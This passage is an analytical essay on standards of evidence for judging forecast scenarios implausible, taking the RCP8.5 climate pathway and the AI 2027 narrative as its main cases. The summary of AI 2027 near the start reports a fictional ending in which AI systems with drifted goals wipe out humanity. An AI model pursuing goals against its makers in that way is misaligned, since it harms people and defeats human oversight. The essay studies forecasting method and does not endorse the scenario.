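# Standards of evidence for calling a forecast scenario's assumptions implausible

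## What it means to call an assumption implausible

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, based on stated assumptions. Companies, armed forces and scientific bodies write scenarios when an outcome depends on too many unknowns for a single prediction to help much. Examples of these unknowns are how fast a population will grow, what a technology will cost in thirty years, and whether a government will keep its promises. An assumption is anything the writer takes as given, such as a number (coal use in 2100, for example), the shape of a curve, a causal link, or a policy.

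Critics often attack a scenario by calling one of these assumptions "implausible", a word with no settled meaning. They may mean that the writer gave no good reason for the assumption, that it is very unlikely to be true, or that it cannot be true. Evidence that would establish one of these claims can be useless for establishing another.

### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, such as "World population will pass nine billion before 2040, with 80 per cent probability." Later events count for or against the person who made it. A projection is the result a model gives if certain inputs hold. A demographer who calculates the population of 2100 by assuming that birth rates stay at today's level has made a projection, even if she thinks that assumption very unlikely to hold. A scenario usually adds the story behind the inputs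 (why birth rates hold, what people eat, who governs), and its writer need not present it as likely.

In practice, people confuse projections, forecasts and scenarios. A reader who forgets the "if" in a projection treats it as a forecast, and a writer who presents a scenario as a best guess has made a forecast. The difference matters to a critic because being unlikely counts against a forecast but may not count against a scenario that its writer offered as a remote but instructive case.

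### Two contested scenarios

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario from 2011, the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways. The number is its radiative forcing in 2100, meaning the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate trap compared with pre-industrial times. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes the four pathways as a stopgap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had a report due in 2013, and climate modellers needed inputs by 2010, too soon for a full set of social and economic storylines. Researchers therefore fixed the forcing levels first, choosing them to span the published range and to lie far enough apart for the resulting climates to differ clearly. The team that built RCP8.5, at the Austrian systems analysis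 institute IIASA, assumed 12 billion people by 2100, slow growth in incomes, slow progress in energy technology, no climate policy and heavy coal use, which Hausfather puts at 6.5 times the 2019 level by 2100. Emissions in RCP8.5 were higher than in about 90 per cent of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, and the team attached no likelihood to it. In April 2026 the researchers who design its successors classed emissions that high as implausible.

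AI 2027 is a narrative about artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group. It begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. By March 2027, AI outperforms the best human programmers. Each generation of systems then speeds up work on the next, and by the end of the year the company has AI far beyond human ability. Meanwhile, China steals one of the models, and the American and Chinese governments race. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI systems, whose goals have drifted from what their makers intended, wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can oversee them, which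 leaves a small group in control of them. Supplements to the story give arguments for its dates, based partly on a quantitative timelines model that has drawn its own criticism.

RCP8.5 and AI 2027 have little in common as objects of criticism. RCP8.5 is a table of inputs for climate models that covers ninety years, most of them still ahead. AI 2027 is a story that covers a few years and dates its events by month.

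### Possible, plausible, probable

Something is possible if logic, physical law and facts already fixed don't rule it out. "Probable" in ordinary speech means more likely than not, but in technical use any outcome has a probability, which may be tiny. "Plausible" is supposed to lie between possible and probable. On the usual view, whatever is probable is also plausible, and whatever is plausible is also possible. This view doesn't specify the boundary between plausible and implausible, which is what disputes over a scenario are nearly always about.

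Published definitions of plausibility differ. In its 2000 report on emissions scenarios, the IPCC asked for descriptions of the future that are "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible". Since coherence and consistency are listed separately, plausibility must add something, presumably a fit with the world outside the scenario, though the phrase doesn't specify what kind. For example, a scenario in which the world gives up electricity by 2030 could be internally consistent without fitting the world outside it. In 2013, Wiek and colleagues proposed that a scenario is plausible if it is "occurrable", meaning roughly that there is enough evidence to think it could occur. This definition requires evidence but not a probability, and a generous reader could accept almost anything possible.

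ScenarioMIP, the group that designs emission scenarios for the world's climate models, ties plausibility to likelihood. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes plausible emission trajectories as those with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the project, quotes a longer draft of the definition in *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. In that draft, a plausible scenario "encompasses a range of outcomes" with non-negligible likelihood. It should also meet criteria from feasibility research, which means being feasible in geophysical, technological, economic, sociocultural and institutional terms.

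A definition of "implausible" needs to refer to a range of values, because any exactly specified future has a probability of almost zero. Emissions in 2100 are very unlikely to be exactly 83.2 billion tonnes, but if that made the figure implausible, every scenario would be implausible. It is more useful to ask whether emissions could be at least that high, or within some range around that figure.

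The five dimensions fit less well with the rest because they concern feasibility, or whether something can be done, and many things that people can do are very unlikely to happen. Bulgaria held three general elections in 2021, for example, but the chance of a given country doing so in a given year is small. An assumption that clearly fails on one dimension therefore gives us a strong reason to call it implausible, but passing all five shows little more than that it is possible.

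Van Vuuren and colleagues also do not put a number on "negligible". One reader could take the limit to be one chance in twenty and another one in a thousand, and both readings would fit the definition. They decline to give probabilities for their scenarios because, they say, the methods for producing them require judgments that researchers in the field do not widely share. They write, "Plausibility is a subjective judgment", and accept that the real future may fall outside their range.

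They also point out that their judgments are conditional. All their scenarios leave out any damage that climate change itself would do to economies and populations, because other researchers add it afterwards. A high-emission scenario can therefore be plausible with that damage left out but much less plausible with it included, and a critic who ignores this condition is judging a different scenario.

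Whether an assumption is called implausible also depends on the date of the judgement and the exact quantity being judged. In 2019 Detlef van Vuuren, lead author of the 2026 paper, told Hausfather that forcing levels of around 8.5 watts per square metre "are not implausible". The 2026 paper calls the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the updated version of RCP8.5, implausible. The two statements may not contradict each other, because the second came after seven more years of evidence and concerns emissions rather than forcing. Methane escaping from thawing tundra, for instance, could increase forcing even if people emitted less.

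### How people use the words

A definition of "plausible" is of little use if readers don't follow it. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested whether people treat "plausible" and "probable" differently when they have to produce numbers. They examined Intuitive Logics, a popular scenario planning method in which participants diagram causes and effects and then give each outcome its two most "extreme, yet still plausible" values. Advocates of the method avoid the word "probable" because they think it ties people to the past, and they expect "plausible" to do this less.

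The experimenters recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through an online platform. Each participant studied a diagram of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and another of the causes of British house prices. One of the two diagrams was simple and the other complex. Participants also saw recent baseline figures from August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months ahead and for house prices a year ahead. The experimenters asked some participants for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "probable" values, but otherwise worded the question identically. The main measure was the gap between each person's high and low values.

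For house prices the average gaps came out as follows.

| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 |

The gap was much wider for "surprising" than for "plausible" or "probable", for both house prices and deaths. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was much smaller. It was not statistically significant for deaths (p = 0.102), but it was for house prices (p = 0.039), at about a quarter of a standard deviation. That test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.08. The high estimates alone did not differ significantly between the two words in either task. The paper's abstract reports that values for "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly, which omits the house-price result.

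Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than finding one. Derbyshire and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small difference between the words. Their participants were lay people who spent about twenty minutes online, whereas a real scenario exercise may occupy a group of specialists for days. The study measured how widely the estimates spread but not whether the wider ranges were more accurate.

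In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how well eleven statements fitted the word used in their instructions. In the "plausible" group, the answers separated statements about likelihood, such as "more likely to happen than not", from statements about a compelling causal story with nothing to block it. In the "surprising" group, the two kinds of statement formed a single set. So at least some people can tell plausibility from probability when they think about what the words mean, but most of the distinction disappears when they have to write down a figure.

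None of the participants had to judge whether anything was "implausible", so applying their results to that word is an inference, though it seems to me a small one.

If the plausible range and the probable range have about the same upper limit, a value just above that limit is both implausible and improbable. A critic who claims to have called a value implausible but not improbable relies on a distinction that most readers will not apply to the numbers. The expert definition used in ScenarioMIP supports the same conclusion, since it also treats implausibility as a matter of very low likelihood.

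It is therefore better to drop the separate category and call an assumption implausible when its probability is negligible given the evidence available at a stated date. This is weaker than "impossible" but stronger than "unlikely", since a one-in-five chance is unlikely but too large to neglect.

Research that Derbyshire and colleagues review suggests that people judge plausibility by fit with what they already know, and that participants in scenario exercises look explicitly to "what has gone on before". An assumption may therefore seem implausible only because it is unfamiliar. Past experience is often good evidence about the future, but a critic who relies on it has to cite actual past rates and comparable events.

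### Unsupported, improbable, impossible

Pielke's article for AEI makes two different complaints about plausibility. The first is that a scenario is unsupported. He objects that ScenarioMIP had apparently not evaluated its proposed high scenario against its own five criteria, and writes that a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre "may or may not ultimately be plausible". The second is that a scenario's assumptions are improbable. An older scenario, SSP3-7.0, assumes that by 2100 population approaches 13 billion and coal use grows fivefold, and he calls neither assumption "remotely plausible in 2025". The lack of an evaluation does not show that a scenario's assumptions are improbable.

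To show that an assumption is unsupported, a critic examines whether the writer gave a good enough reason for it. Even if the critic succeeds, the assumption may still be true. For example, a fatal error in the model behind AI 2027's dates would remove a reason to expect superhuman programmers in March 2027, but the date could still turn out right. The writer could also respond with a better reason.

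A critic who calls an assumption improbable needs evidence about the world, such as past rates of change, prices, the expectations of informed people, or events since publication. The critic should say how improbable the assumption is and how good the knowledge behind that estimate is. Suppose two people each give a 2 per cent chance that AI will automate its own research within two years. One has studied a long record of comparable technologies, and the other cannot picture how it would happen. The second person should revise their estimate substantially on learning the first relevant fact. Derbyshire and colleagues warn against dismissing a high-impact outcome because of its low estimated probability when that estimate is based on little knowledge.

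A claim that an assumption is impossible needs an argument that it breaks a physical limit or contradicts something else in the scenario. For example, the world cannot burn more coal than the ground holds. Ten years of falling coal use would not show that growth is impossible, even if it made growth look unlikely, because coal use could rise again. Claims of impossibility are also the easiest to refute, since one real instance is enough.

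An assumption can pass one of these tests and fail another, and its plausibility can change over time even if the scenario doesn't. Hausfather thought that unabated growth in coal may have been "a quite reasonable assumption in 2010" but seemed quite unlikely by 2019, even without new climate policies. On that view, a critic in 2019 could fairly call the assumption improbable without faulting the original reasons for choosing it.

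## Establish what the scenario claims and which assumptions carry it

A critic can show that an assumption is very improbable without undermining the scenario, because the assumption may not be part of the scenario or the conclusion may hardly depend on it. Both possibilities are easy to check, so it makes sense to check them before collecting evidence.

### What kind of claim the scenario makes

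The evidence needed to reject a scenario depends on what its writer claims. An engineer who maps the streets that would flood if a dam failed is working out a what-if, so evidence that the dam is sound has no bearing on her claim that the water would reach those streets. The writer of a worst case also claims that the outcome is near the bad end of what could happen. A critic can rebut this by showing that the outcome is well beyond that end, or that something much worse could easily happen. A central estimate puts the outcome near the middle of the range, so good evidence that things will probably turn out milder is enough to defeat it. A writer can also present an outcome as one serious possibility, likely enough to prepare for. To defeat that, a critic has to show that its probability is very low, which is much harder than showing that another outcome is more likely.

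Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario began as a worst case. Its high rank among the baselines, or no-policy scenarios, of the time doesn't show how likely it was, because researchers don't write scenarios in proportion to their likelihood. Many later users nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. RCP8.5 was also very widely used. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, an article on a University of Hamburg blog, explains that most studies of climate effects compare a high-emission future with a low one, and that a wide gap between the two makes an effect easier to see.

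Evidence that coal use will probably stay far below the level in RCP8.5 refutes the "business as usual" reading. Hausfather and Peters argued along these lines in *Nature* in 2020, and the IPCC wrote in 2022 that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but should not be presented as typical business-as-usual projections. These arguments do not rule out RCP8.5 as a worst case. That requires the stronger argument, which ScenarioMIP's designers made in 2026, that emissions so high no longer belong even at the top of the plausible range. When Donald Trump posted in May 2026 that a United Nations committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong, he was treating the scenario as a failed forecast.

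The misreading can also help supporters of climate policy by exaggerating what policy has achieved. The medium scenario in the new set leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Someone who thinks the world was on the RCP8.5 path will credit policy and cheaper clean energy with the whole 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the medium scenario with the average of the baselines, about 3.5°C, and get a reduction of roughly 0.7°C. They add that nobody can know the true baseline.

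With AI 2027, the confusion is about the year in the title. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines this as AI that would let the leading company, using 5 per cent of its computing budget, run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecasters' median dates for its arrival (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived) were later than 2027. Jurkovic gave 2028, Lifland 2030, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch a combined 2033. In *comments on ai 2027*, a critic called the title "very odd" for this reason. One of the forecasters replied that 2027 was roughly the modal (single most likely) year for each author of the timelines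 forecast, and that neither Jurkovic nor the FutureSearch forecasters had written the scenario.

The mode and the median can differ by years when a distribution is lopsided. In one version of Lifland's model from May 2025, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is February 2029, and the central 80 per cent runs from April 2026 to 2052. The median is later because the event could come decades after the most likely year but only a little before it.

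The critic was right that 2027 was not a central estimate, but a median of 2030 is weak evidence against the claim that 2027 could still be a serious possibility. The critic also pointed out that, by the forecasters' own dates, the public would see the warning fail shortly before it was needed. That seems a fair complaint about the title, but it isn't evidence about when superhuman coders will arrive.

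The conditions attached to a claim are easy to overlook. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast is conditional on no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Expecting regulators to step in is therefore a reason to doubt that events will follow the scenario, but not a reason to doubt this forecast.

It also matters which version of a forecast is being assessed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier timelines model and put full automation of coding three to five years later than that model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches that milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. The definition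 does not mention working 30 times as fast. Press coverage of these changes contained enough errors that the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Comparing a 2025 date with a 2026 date is informative only if both refer to the same milestone and the same kind of estimate.

### Assumption-based planning

The American research institute RAND developed a method for finding important assumptions while helping the US Army with long-range planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. The Army's concept for future operations included the assumptions that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and that its long-range weapons would be effective. The first was unimportant by RAND's test, even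 though the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight with allies, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The second was important because the concept would be in serious trouble if the weapons did not work.

The RAND team and the concept's developers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. In the sample of nine that the team published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is a single case, but it suggests that a critic who checks only a scenario's table of inputs may miss important assumptions. To find the unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues asked what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to make sense. They then searched the documents for places where the plan relied on that condition, and checked whether anyone had discussed what to do if it failed.

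Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the earlier report, changed "important" to "load-bearing" and illustrated the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The planner lists the assumptions and picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, where "vulnerable" means that later events could overturn them. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing in any case, but it is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date and pretty solid if it is for a spouse's birthday. The remaining steps are to choose signposts that would show an assumption failing (a forecast of rain), to shore it up (reserving the table), and to prepare for its failure (arranging to borrow a neighbour's car).

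Dewar also describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised when the consultants listed this as an assumption. The market turned before the company had properly considered a downturn.

A critic of a scenario needs the first two of these steps, with a small change. When an assumption is a number, the critic has to replace it with a reasonable alternative value and check whether the conclusion still holds. Negating the assumption is not enough, because "coal use grows sixfold" is false even if coal use grows 5.9-fold, a difference that would not change the conclusion.

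None of the published baseline scenarios includes new climate policy, yet Hausfather and colleagues note that total carbon dioxide emissions across these baselines ranged down to about those of RCP4.5, a much lower pathway than RCP8.5, depending on the social and economic assumptions and the model. The absence of new policy is therefore not enough to produce emissions like those in RCP8.5, which also depend on assumptions about population, income, technology and coal.

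Whether the coal assumption is essential also depends on the claim being made. Climate Matters reports a defence of RCP8.5 by Schwalm and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that the scenario would remain crucial for assessing extreme physical risks even if its coal figures were unrealistic, because thawing permafrost or forest fires could add carbon to the atmosphere. The claim that people could emit this much by burning fossil fuels depends on the coal assumption, but a critic of the broader claim that the climate could be disturbed this much by some route must also address permafrost and fires. The defence supports the broader claim rather than the one about fossil fuels, and anyone who relies on it should say so.

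### Measuring how much an assumption matters

If a scenario comes with a model, sensitivity analysis can measure how much the model's results depend on each assumption. In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst changes a single input, holds the others fixed and records how far the result moves. In a global analysis, the analyst varies all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations from their ranges, then estimates how much of the spread in the results comes from each input and how much from interactions between inputs. The one-at-a-time method is easier to do and explain, but it can mislead, as AI 2027's timelines model shows.

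One of the two methods in that model extends a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research organisation METR had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, on METR's tasks. He gave a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 10 per cent chance that doublings would slow down, and a 45 per cent chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before.

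Call the length of the first doubling T and the fraction by which each doubling shortens a. The first doubling takes T, the second T(1 − a), the third T(1 − a)², and so on. Adding up n of these gives

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T/a. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the horizon becomes infinite at T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that happens after 45 months.

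Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours multiplies the horizon by 80,000, which takes 16.3 doublings. The table gives the months needed, first with a = 0.1 and then with doublings of constant length. These figures are calculated from the curve alone and leave out the model's allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

| Input changed | Months if a = 0.1 | Months if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 73 |
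| Start at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes | 41 | 100 |
| Require 1.5 working months (Jurkovic's figure) | 29 | 45 |
| Require 1,200 working years (top of Lifland's range) | 41 | 104 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 | 147 |

Suppose a critic proves that METR overstated the 15-minute figure by a factor of 60. In the superexponential case, the correction delays the result by less than four months. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months wherever the curve starts, and the six or so extra doublings come at the end, when each takes less than a month. Even a system that began with a horizon of a millionth of a second would reach ten working years in under 45 months. So the challenge to the starting value is idle, but the reason it is idle ought to draw the critic's attention to a. Halving a to 0.05 lengthens the wait from 37 months to 51, and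 setting it to zero lengthens it to 73. The initial doubling time matters just as much, because the total is proportional to it. (Whether Lifland and Jurkovic had good grounds for 10 per cent is a separate question.)

The right-hand column shows the weakness of changing one input at a time. If doublings have constant length, the same correction to the starting value delays the forecast by 27 months instead of four. How much the starting value matters therefore depends on a, and an analyst who tested different starting values only at a = 0.1 would miss this.

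The inputs may also depend on one another. Lifland argues that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth from that point, because the case for such growth is stronger at long horizons. A large enough cut to the starting horizon would then weaken the assumption of superexponential growth, which had kept the cut from mattering much. Kokotajlo had the same problem with the group's later model. AI Futures Project reports that switching to exponential growth with his other inputs fixed delayed his date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. He doubted that he should hold the others fixed, since a different growth curve would change what he took a given horizon to mean. With a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, exponential growth gave 2030.

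The choice between superexponential and exponential growth matters less in the complete 2025 model than in the curve alone. With median inputs, the model gives January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a gap of 20 months, compared with 36 for the curve alone. Much of the difference comes from the model's allowance for AI speeding up research, which shortens the longer wait by more months. The forecast also depends on the size of that allowance. When Lifland revised it in May 2025 to better account for diminishing returns, the median in the time-horizon method moved 13 months later, the largest effect of any change he made. In the same revision, new estimates of growth in computing power and the research workforce did not change that median.

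The critic has to settle what the scenario claims before using the sensitivity analysis to judge whether the conclusion depends on the assumed curve. If the conclusion is that superhuman coders arrive in early 2027, it does, since the alternative curve moves the date to late 2028. If the conclusion is only that they could arrive before 2030, the 2025 model supports it with either curve.

The other method, on which Lifland places more weight, starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic show a curve fitted to past scores that reaches this level in 2026, but their simulation draws the date from ranges that the forecasters chose by judgement. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031. The fitted curve may attract criticism because it is easy to see, but refuting it would not change the output unless the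 forecasters then revised their ranges. The value of a also matters less in this method, because growth in time horizons is only one of the seven gaps that the method adds together.

### A correct criticism with a small effect

In *The IPCC Emission Scenarios* (2003), Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, objected that the emission scenarios the IPCC published in 2000 compared countries' incomes at market exchange rates. Market rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a dollar changed into rupees buys more in India than it does in the United States. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parities, which compare what incomes can buy. Many of the scenarios had poor countries catching up with rich ones. Castles and Henderson reasoned that if the initial gap was too wide, the growth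 needed to close it was too high, and so were the emissions.

Nakićenović and colleagues (2003), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *IPCC SRES Revisited* that long-term energy models routinely used market rates and that some of the scenarios also reported incomes at purchasing power parity. The criticism was still sound as a point about comparing living standards, but how much it changed the scenarios' emissions remained in dispute.

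Holtsmark and Alfsen (2005), in *PPP Correction of the IPCC Emission Scenarios*, argued that comparing incomes at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates changed the scenarios' emissions very little. Emissions per person equal income per person multiplied by emissions per dollar of income, and the correction alters both. In an invented example, a poor country emits one tonne per person and has an income per person of $1,000 at market rates, or $3,000 at purchasing power parity. A rich country emits ten tonnes per person and has an income per person of $30,000 by either measure. At market rates, the poor country's income has to grow 30-fold to catch up and its emissions per dollar have to fall by two-thirds, so its emissions per person rise tenfold. At purchasing power parity, its income has to grow only tenfold and its emissions per dollar already match the rich country's,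 so its emissions per person also rise tenfold.

The cancellation depends on correcting both quantities. McKibbin, Pearce and Stegman (2004), in *Long Run Projections for Climate Change Scenarios*, used a model in which the two effects did not cancel, and found emissions about 40 per cent higher by 2100 when they measured the income gap at market rates. The size of the error therefore depended on what else the modeller allowed to change. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC sided with the smaller estimates. It concluded that the choice of exchange rate does not appreciably affect projected emissions if modellers apply it consistently, and that any difference is small compared with the uncertainty about factors such as technological change.

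## Decide who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be

There is no agreed threshold for a "negligible" probability, so a critic and a defender of RCP8.5 can agree that emissions that high have a 1 per cent chance of occurring and still disagree about whether the scenario is plausible. Their disagreement is about where to set the threshold, so more research on coal markets may not resolve it.

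If the two sides had each named a limit before looking at the evidence, either could have lost the argument. Someone who picks the limit afterwards can always find one that gives the verdict they prefer, and may do so without noticing. For the same reason, medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before collecting data. The two sides need to agree in advance on who loses if neither has adequate evidence (the burden of proof), and on how low the probability has to be before the scenario stops mattering.

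### Two rules for admitting a possibility

The philosopher Gregor Betz has compared two rules for deciding which scenarios to consider, and Curry (2010), a climate scientist, summarises them on her blog. The stricter rule, "modal inductivism", puts the burden of proof on the scenario's writer, because a statement about the future counts as possible only if someone has positively inferred it from existing knowledge. Under the more permissive "modal falsificationism", people can invent scenarios freely, and the critic must show that a scenario is incompatible with existing knowledge to remove it from the list.

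Betz defended the permissive rule in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009) and criticised the IPCC for following the strict one. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) gives an example from the IPCC's 2001 report, which took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate model simulations, although the models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. A coastal planner who read the top of that range as the worst case would have taken the lack of proof that the sea could rise further as proof that it could not.

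Taken literally, the strict rule also admits almost no scenarios. Betz points out that a model's assumptions must be jointly consistent with what scientists know before its result can show that an outcome is possible. Climate, energy and economic models all contain simplifications that their builders know are false. By this standard, the timelines model behind AI 2027 could not show even that a superhuman coder might arrive in 2027, and a rival model that used similar simplifications to support 2040 would fail the same test.

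The permissive rule has the opposite fault. The philosopher Joel Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), objects that it counts a claim as possible even when we simply know too little to exclude it. He imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether the six-year-old next door hacked his offline computer game while the computer was switched off. The child can't exclude this because he knows so little about hacking. Katzav also points out that in the 1970s and 1980s, nobody could exclude carbon dioxide emissions delaying the next ice age by 10,000, 50,000 or 90,000 years. The models of the time were too crude to support any particular figure, and a planner who took every figure seriously would have had too many possibilities to reason about.

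The permissive rule also makes it very hard to dismiss a broad outcome, because a critic can refute only the routes to it that someone has described. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, its safety group argued that no consistent physical account allowed the collider to create a stable black hole that would swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he notes that there might be a consistent account that nobody has yet described. A strict reading of the permissive rule would therefore keep the black hole on the list for ever.

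*What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) treats the choice between the traditional rules as a dilemma and recommends distinguishing several kinds of possibility. Three labels are enough in practice: shown to be possible, shown to be inconsistent with what we know, and open. Katzav gives a test for "shown to be possible". The scenario must not be known to be false, and it must be consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures "the basic way things are" in its domain, meaning the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms there. Defenders of a scenario therefore have to explain how something like the known mechanisms could produce the outcome, but they don't have to check it against every known fact. On Katzav's account, a delayed ice age passed this test once climate models of intermediate complexity began to produce one.

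Katzav's test avoids the worst results of both rules, but it is easier to apply to ice ages than to AI research because climate scientists can appeal to physical laws. Informed people can disagree about whether any existing account of how AI speeds up AI research is even roughly right. The test will therefore leave many AI scenarios open, and someone will still have to decide whether to act on them.

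### "Cannot be ruled out"

The IPCC used the permissive rule to defend RCP8.5. Its sixth assessment report acknowledged the debate about the scenario's emissions but said that climate projections based on it could still be valuable, because the concentrations it reaches "cannot be ruled out". Pielke replies that the IPCC gives no criteria for ruling a scenario out, which leaves RCP8.5 in use by default and shifts the burden of proof to its critics. He compares this to Bertrand Russell's example of someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove the claim, but that would be no reason to believe it. Pielke wants a scenario's proponents to show that it is plausible before researchers give it priority, and to keep showing this over time.

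Pielke is right that the criteria are missing. If the IPCC doesn't specify what would rule a scenario out, it can say of any scenario that it "cannot be ruled out". The comparison with Russell's teapot is less helpful. We dismiss the teapot because we know a good deal about how objects get into orbit and have no reason to think anyone launched a teapot, so the sceptic does have evidence. A critic who calls RCP8.5 implausible needs evidence too, and much of it is available because coal use and energy prices, unlike an undetectable teapot, can be measured.

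Like Schwalm and colleagues, the IPCC argued that natural feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, could produce the climate of RCP8.5 even if people emitted less. Pielke calls such a world a "climate unicorn" and reports that none of the more than 5,000 IPCC scenarios since 2000 combines total emissions at or below those of RCP4.5 with forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre.

How much we can infer from this absence depends on whether the 5,000 scenarios would have contained a unicorn if one were possible. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that previous ScenarioMIP experiments fed carbon dioxide concentrations into the climate models, which left out uncertainty about how the carbon cycle responds to warming. In the new round, most experiments feed in emissions, and each model calculates the concentration. If the scenarios in Pielke's count also relied on central estimates of the carbon cycle,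 they could not have shown a strong feedback, and concluding from them that none exists would repeat the 2001 mistake about sea level. But naming a feedback does not show that it is large enough to make up the difference between 4.5 and 8.5 watts. The unicorn is therefore an open possibility, and anyone who uses RCP8.5 as a stand-in for it should describe it that way.

### When the two sides disagree about the criteria

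In a dispute about renewable electricity, one side set the standard of proof alone. In *Burden of proof*, Heard, Brook and colleagues (2017) reviewed 24 studies of electricity systems that run entirely on renewable sources. They held that no empirical or historical evidence showed such systems to be feasible, and they scored the studies against four criteria. Each study had to use mainstream forecasts of energy demand, simulate supply and demand over short intervals and through extreme weather, identify the transmission lines the system would need, and provide for ancillary services, which keep the grid's voltage and frequency steady. The highest score was four out of seven, and Heard and colleagues concluded that none of the studies had shown its system to be feasible.

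In *Response to 'Burden of proof'* (2017), Brown, Bischof-Niemz and colleagues accepted that the criteria were important but argued that engineers could meet them at low cost, without affecting the studies' main conclusions or the systems' technical feasibility. They added that other researchers had already dealt with all of the issues.

Heard and colleagues scored individual studies, but the dispute was about electricity systems. A study that left out transmission lost points even if another study covered it and the two together might answer the question. The score was also unweighted, so a study lost as much for an omission that would be cheap to fix as for one that would be ruinously expensive. The reply by Brown and colleagues works only if the fixes are cheap, and they must prove that. Both sides could have agreed beforehand to count an omission only if fixing it would change a study's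 conclusion, which is the test for a load-bearing assumption.

Demanding historical evidence is a version of the strict rule. No large country had run entirely on wind and solar power when Heard and colleagues wrote, but every technology lacks a precedent until someone first builds it. It is reasonable to say that a system without a precedent hasn't been shown to be possible, but the lack of precedent is a poor reason to call it impossible.

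### A threshold from the cost of a precaution

How improbable a scenario must be before people can ignore it depends on what they would do about it. Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the scenario happens, and that it prevents a loss L if the scenario does happen. Let p be the scenario's probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than its cost:

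p × L > C, or p > C/L

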